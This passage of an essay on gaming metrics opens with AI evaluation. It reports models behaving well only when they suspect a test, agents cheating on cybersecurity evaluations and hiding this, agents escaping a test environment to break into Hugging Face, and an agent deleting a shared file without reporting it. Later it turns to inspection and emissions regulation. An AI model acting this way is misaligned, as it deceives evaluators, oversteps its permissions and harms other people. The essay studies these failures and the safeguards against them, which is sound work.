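Anthropic published the rise in suspicion that it saw in Sonnet 4.5. If another developer saw the same rise and released only the improved score, the omission would be deliberate, even if the behaviour itself arose by accident.

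Models are also much less accurate at recognising tests than Volkswagen's software was. A model roughly as accurate as the best one in Li's study might recognise 80 per cent of tests but mistake 20 per cent of real conversations for tests. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would still behave well in a fifth of its real conversations. It would also fail to recognise about 40 cases in a 200-case benchmark as tests, which should be enough for an evaluator to notice a problem. That would not work if all 200 cases shared an obvious format, because the model would probably recognise nearly all of them.

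### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An agent can also raise its score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI gives agents cybersecurity tasks in which they must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Another AI model then reads the records of their attempts and flags any cheating.

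Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat without being told to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. The monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. AISI also reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any published score.

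When asked about the cheating, the agents did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

In one evaluation, a setup error by staff made the task impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In a more serious case, also in July, an attempt to raise a test score became a safety failure. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for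 the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Cheating can greatly distort benchmark results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. An instruction not to cheat, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but in four models an anti-cheating instruction increased it. By contrast, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, reported in late 2025 that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. The two studies tested different models and tasks, so their results cannot be used to measure how fast the problem has grown.

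Inflated scores on these tasks make a model look better at hacking than it is, so a regulator relying on them would err on the side of caution. The same behavior would be dangerous in an agent that checks the safety of other systems, because a false pass could hide a real fault.

### What happens when developers aim at the ranking

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan turned the cheating rate into a public safety score. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

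| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences in this table are hard to dismiss. An average of 62.8 per cent means that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs of at least several scenarios. The order near the top is less certain, because each of the 25 scenarios can move the average by up to four percentage points. A model that always cheated in one scenario and almost never in the others would score about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. If Gray Swan had replaced one scenario, the gap between the first two rows could have been much smaller or larger.

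The scores are probably most informative now, before developers have had time to respond to them. A low rate is good publicity, and customers may soon ask for one. Gray Swan keeps its test cases private, so models can't learn them from the web. But developers know what the benchmark measures and can invent thousands of similar tasks, as Anthropic did with the blackmail scenarios. Closed models also usually run on servers that their developers control, so a developer might be able to find the test prompts in its records.

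Detecting cheating more objectively would not prevent this. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can tell when an agent takes one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, either of which can be wrong. But the score then depends on the planted shortcuts, and an agent could learn to avoid those while still using others.

A model may also be used under different conditions from those of the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six advanced models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated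 alone. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a team that includes one cheat.

If developers aim at the ranking, most models will probably have rates close to zero. Kutasov's experiments suggest two ways that could happen. One developer might train its agents on thousands of invented storage-clearing tasks, and another might teach its agents why cheating is wrong. Both could then report a rate of 1 per cent, and the difference between their agents would appear only in work that the benchmark does not cover.

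## Choosing safeguards and checking a metric in use

A designer can make most kinds of gaming harder, but each safeguard has drawbacks and tends to shift gaming to another route. A sensible place to start is the easiest way to game the metric, where *k* in the earlier model is largest. The designer should then ask what people would do once that route is closed.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Strongest evidence | Cost | Gaming it invites next |
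|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced or random measurement | Behaving well only under test | Randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in India, described below | Travel, and wasted visits to closed sites | Hiding the evidence, buying tip-offs |
| An auditor whom the audited party neither picks nor pays | False reports | Randomised trial in Gujarat, though higher fees and backchecks came with it | A central fund and someone to assign auditors | Side contracts and favours |
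| A held-out measure | None directly, but it exposes most of them | Road measurements that led to Volkswagen's exposure | A second measurement that nobody may reward | Pressure to turn it into a target |
| Measurement in normal use | Tuning to the test | Much lower NOx from diesels approved with a road test | Results that vary more and are harder to compare | Tuning to the permitted conditions |
| A baseline set by someone with no stake | Inflating the baseline | Mostly forecasts, for forest carbon credits | Data collection, loss of local knowledge | Joining only where the baseline is generous |
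| A sliding reward | Adjusting cases near a pass mark | Indirect: bunching at pass marks in China and England | No clear minimum standard, rewards for luck | Small distortions everywhere, which leave no bunching |
| Several metrics that are hard to improve together | Moving effort to what is measured | Mostly theory | More data, less clear priorities | One trick that improves them all |

The safeguard in the last row depends on choosing metrics with different weaknesses. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating if they can cheat on every test. None of the seven safeguards reliably stops a surgeon from turning away the sickest patients. To prevent this, the designer has to count the patients the surgeon refused or adjust his death rate for how ill his patients were.

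### Random inspection

In a trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) compared police stations that kept a drunk-driving checkpoint at the best location with stations that rotated it among three (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*). The trial covered 183 stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers had learned about the checkpoints and changed their behaviour.

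The trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), reports that these reductions occurred over a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. It also estimates that the best policy would place half the checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. Those checks would catch fewer people, but without them drunk drivers could use those roads to avoid being caught.

An experiment in Chile suggests that inspectors can also visit too often. Every September the government bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, while the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, varied how often inspectors visited market vendors and how predictable the visits were. As a held-out measure, they sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake.

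Inspectors' predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits worked less well than occasional ones because vendors learned something from each visit about how inspectors searched. Many vendors hid their hake but kept selling it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model. Suppose a vendor earns $10 a day from illegal hake, the fine is $50, and she expects a visit on 30 per cent of days. Selling openly would cost her $15 a day in expected fines, so she stops. She then learns a way to hide the fish that costs $2 a day and fools the inspector 60 per cent of the time. Her expected fine drops to $6 a day, which leaves a profit of $2 after the cost of hiding, so she starts again. More visits would raise the expected fine but also help her get better at hiding.

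An inspector could respond by varying how they search as well as when. Sometimes it is simpler to inform consumers instead. In an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) found that an information campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign.

### When to announce the inspection

Telling people in advance what will be checked is sometimes better than surprising them. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to work out when a school should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover. The answer depends on how much effort or money it takes to learn and to monitor.

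Suppose police can watch 10 kilometres of a 100-kilometre road, and speeding is worth $2 per kilometre to each driver. If the fine is $30 for each kilometre and nobody knows where the police are, speeding costs an average of $3 per kilometre, so drivers slow down everywhere. If the fine is only $10, speeding costs an average of $1, so drivers speed everywhere, and the police should instead announce where they will be. Drivers will then slow down for those 10 kilometres, where they would be sure to pay $10 to gain $2.

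By the same reasoning, Lazear would tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires. A regulator with three inspectors for 500 workshops is in a similar position. If her penalties are too weak to make every workshop comply with every rule, she may do more good by announcing that this year's inspections will cover machine guards. She should choose the item that prevents the most serious harm, because the workshops may neglect the others.

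### Undisclosed criteria

A regulator can also announce the inspection but not how much each result will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses this by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. In the model, an employer needs a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which one he finds easier. If the employer publishes a fixed rate for each task, she cannot get both kinds of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to do both tasks. If she raises the rate for one task to motivate workers who find it hard, workers who find it easy will do only that task.

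Their solution is to commit to two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin to choose between them. The worker does not learn which one applies until the work is done.

For example, suppose a maintenance crew can service 11 valves or 10 alarms in a week, or split its time equally between them. A coin toss will decide whether the company pays $100 for each valve or $100 for each alarm.

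| How the crew spends the week | Pay if valves count | Pay if alarms count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on valves | $1,100 | $0 | $550 |
| Half on each | $550 | $500 | $525 |

Splitting the time costs the crew $25 on average but removes almost all the risk, so a cautious crew will do both jobs. A crew that cares only about average pay will still service just the valves.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if she does not much need both tasks done. Secrecy wins in three kinds of case:

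- The worker only slightly prefers one task.
- He strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure his work accurately.
- The measurement errors are small, or tend to affect both tasks in the same way.

Safety often requires balance, since working alarms are little help if the valves fail. But the worker bears extra risk under this scheme and will want higher pay for it. The results are mathematical, and the paper does not test them on real workers.

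### What to keep open

People who do not know the criteria cannot easily challenge an unfair result or learn what to improve. Manheim warns that secrecy and random rewards can both seem unfair, and that secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded. Officials who run the scheme may also leak the details, especially if their own performance depends on the results.

Openness can prevent honest mistakes too. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), who all worked at the EPA, write in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* that, in their experience, most problems with monitoring power plants came from plants misunderstanding the rules. The EPA publishes a long manual, gives plants software to check their own reports, and releases the emissions data so that researchers and traders can examine them.

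It keeps some of its checks private, however. In one, it looks for plants whose fuel use does not match the electricity they produce, and it uses the results to decide where to send auditors. In general, it seems good for a regulator to publish the goal, the definitions, the penalties and past results, but keep the dates, places and sampled cases secret until after the checks. If she chooses them by lottery, she can also publish how the draw worked, which makes it harder to accuse her of singling anyone out.

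### How large the penalty must be

An inspection deters gaming only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

Smallest deterrent penalty = gain ÷ (share of cases checked × share of cheats that a check catches)

Suppose gaming a metric earns a company $1 million and the regulator checks one case in five. If a check always detects gaming, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make gaming unprofitable on average. If a check detects it only half the time, the chance of getting caught is one in ten and the penalty must exceed $10 million. These totals include any repayment of the gain, so if the company must also return the $1 million, the fine itself must exceed $4 million in the first case and $9 million in the second.

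*Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy* (Sigman, 2012) applies the same reasoning to emissions trading, in which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. In the EU's scheme from 2005 to 2007, a company caught without enough allowances paid €40 per missing tonne and still had to supply the allowance, which cost €18 on average. Cheating saved €18 per tonne but cost €58 if discovered, so the chance of discovery had to exceed 31 per cent to make cheating unprofitable. When the allowance price peaked at €30, the chance had to exceed 43 per cent.

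American penalties were much steeper. Schakenbach and colleagues report that in 2004 a power plant paid $2,963 for each excess ton of sulphur dioxide, when an allowance cost about $300. The plant also had to make up the missing allowance, so by Sigman's formula a detection rate of just over 9 per cent was enough. The fine was automatic, which avoided most court cases. The owners of four generating units paid about $1.4 million that year for emissions they could have covered with $139,500 worth of allowances.

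Sigman gives several reasons why governments rarely try to save money by inspecting almost nobody and imposing enormous fines. A company cannot pay more than it has, very large fines can seem unfair, and violators will spend more on fighting them in court. Large fines also make false accusations more harmful, so a regulator should repeat a suspicious measurement before imposing one.

Reported compliance in the EU scheme was high, even though companies probably didn't expect to be caught often enough for official fines alone to deter them. Some violations may have gone unnoticed, but Sigman thinks companies probably also feared damaging their reputations and losing future free allowances. Publishing violators' names could therefore let a regulator deter cheating with fewer inspections.

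### Making missing data expensive

Someone who expects a bad reading may prefer no reading at all. The US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, makes missing readings costly. Most plants monitor their emissions continuously and must report a figure for every hour they operate. If the monitor fails, the plant must report a substitute value and hold allowances to cover it as if it were a real measurement.

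The substitute value depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the monitor has been. The table gives the rule for sulphur dioxide from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, as it stood in August 2026. The last column applies the rule to a 30-hour gap at an invented plant that recorded 400 parts per million just before and after it. In the previous 720 valid hours, the plant's readings had a 90th percentile of 500, a 95th percentile of 550 and a maximum of 700. Its worst-case value is 2,000.

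| Hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile, or that average if higher | 500 |
| 90 to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile, or that average if higher | 550 |
| 80 to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading | 700 |
| Below 80% | Worst-case value for the plant | Worst-case value for the plant | 2,000 |

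(Plants that can prove their sulphur controls were working during the gap may use lower values in the bottom two rows.)

The rule gives plants a reason to repair a monitor quickly, and regulators do not have to prove that anyone switched it off on purpose. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that, under a related rule, a plant must scale up its reported emissions if an accuracy test finds that a working monitor consistently reads too low.

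The rule for gaps still has a weak point, because a plant that runs all year can lose 438 hours of data and stay at 95 per cent. It could have 18 gaps of 24 hours, each filled with an ordinary average. In principle, the operator could switch the monitor off whenever the sulphur controls failed. A regulator should therefore check whether short gaps tend to coincide with equipment faults or unusually dirty fuel.

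Schakenbach and colleagues report compliance of about 99 per cent and give these incentives much of the credit. They helped to run the programme, and the figure doesn't show how much of the compliance was due to the missing-data rule rather than to continuous monitoring and automatic fines. But the rule has lasted, as part of a set of monitoring requirements that the agency first issued in January 1993 and that other emissions trading programmes have since adopted, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

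Other metrics could also count missing results as failures. A hospital could count every emergency patient with no recorded departure time as having waited too long, and an AI evaluator could count crashed test runs as failures. This works only if the regulator knows how many results to expect. A power plant must report one reading for every hour it operates, so a missing reading is obvious, but an unreported injury leaves no gap in the records.

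### A routine check

Four comparisons can help detect gaming once a metric is in use. They are most useful if someone also makes them before the reward begins, as a baseline.

1. Compare the metric with a held-out measure. A constant gap may only mean that the two count different things, but a gap that opens after the reward begins is suspicious.
2. Look for bunching just inside any pass mark, using the density test if there are enough reports.
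3. Compare watched and unwatched periods, such as days with and without an inspector on site.
4. See whether minor cases have fallen while severe ones have not. Severe cases are usually harder to hide or reclassify.

Each of the four comparisons will sometimes flag an honest site. If each flags 5 per cent of honest sites, and the errors are independent, about 19 per cent of honest sites will be flagged at least once. In a company with 40 honest sites, that would be seven or eight, so a flag should lead to an audit rather than a penalty.

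Someone also has to check that training still does not reward the held-out measure. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this *chain of thought* for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It is less trustworthy if training rewards a model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to leave out anything that looks bad. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed this reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models.

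Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the problem. If the samples are independent, the chance of including at least one affected episode is over 99.9 per cent, but the inspector would have to know what to look for. Random checks can easily miss rarer faults. A separate error had affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes, so 100 samples would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including an affected episode.

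### An invented case

A company runs 50 care homes for elderly people. In January it starts paying 40 of the managers a bonus for every quarter in which their home records ten falls or fewer. The other ten managers have older contracts and get no bonus. At the end of the year, the company's safety director compares the 40 homes' figures with the previous year's.

| | Year before the bonus | First year of the bonus |
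|---|---|---|
| Recorded falls | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Broken hips | 60 | 58 |
| Quarterly reports of 9 or 10 falls | 28 | 46 |
| Quarterly reports of 11 or 12 falls | 33 | 8 |

Recorded falls are down 30 per cent, but broken hips have barely changed. If serious falls had also dropped by 30 per cent, there would have been about 42 broken hips. But the numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in twenty. Reported falls cluster just inside the limit for the bonus. Homes recorded about 0.12 falls a day when a nurse from head office was visiting, compared with 0.09 on other days.

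Part of the drop has an innocent explanation. In the same January, the company stopped counting cases in which a carer gently lowers a resident to the floor. The director applies the new definition to the previous year's records, which removes 240 of the 2,000 falls. Under the same definition, recorded falls dropped from 1,760 to 1,400, or by 20 per cent.

She then asks the ambulance service for its records of calls to the homes after falls. The managers did not know that anyone would compare these with their own records. The homes' records include 92 of 100 calls sampled from the year before the bonus, but only 70 of 100 from the year after. If staff recorded other falls at the same rates, this change alone would reduce 1,760 recorded falls to about 1,340, slightly below the 1,400 actually recorded.

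Difficulty with the new recording software the company introduced that spring is another possible innocent explanation, but it seems unlikely. The ten homes without a bonus used the same software, and about 90 per cent of their ambulance calls appear in the records in both years.

The director concludes that the new definition accounts for 240 of the 600 missing falls, and that unrecorded falls probably account for most or all of the rest. Her samples are also consistent with a real improvement of up to about 9 per cent. They do not show which managers told staff to leave falls out, or whether staff did so on their own, so she would need interviews before disciplining anyone.

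### Repairing or retiring a metric

A metric is worth repairing if the fault is specific, someone knows how to fix it, and a held-out measure shows that the outcome is improving. England's four-hour target was worth keeping on those grounds, even though hospitals gamed it. Removing the reward is better if the outcome has not improved after a repair, if the gaming itself hurts people, or if much depends on the metric and nobody can find an independent way to check it. A metric also loses most of its use once almost everyone gets a top score.

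The care company should stop paying bonuses for low numbers of falls. A nurse may not follow up a fall that nobody records, so the gaming could harm residents. The company also should not base the bonus on ambulance calls, although they have proved more reliable, because managers could then earn it by not calling an ambulance.

The company can remove the reward and still record falls to prevent them. It should warn its board that the number recorded will probably rise. If recorded falls return to about 1,760 while ambulance calls stay level, that will be further evidence that staff had been hiding falls.

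Manheim suggests several replacements for the bonus. One is human judgement, which is harder to game with a single trick but encourages people to flatter the judge. Another is to set a minimum standard instead of rewarding every improvement. But a limit can become a target too. He cites an account of airlines that responded to a legal maximum on crews' working hours by scheduling them as close to it as possible. In some cases he would not measure the goal at all.

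Manheim also recommends setting dates in advance for reviewing a metric. The first review should come early. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to monitor nurses and penalise offenders that worked well at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had found ways to undermine it. Anyone evaluating the scheme after six months would have judged it a success.
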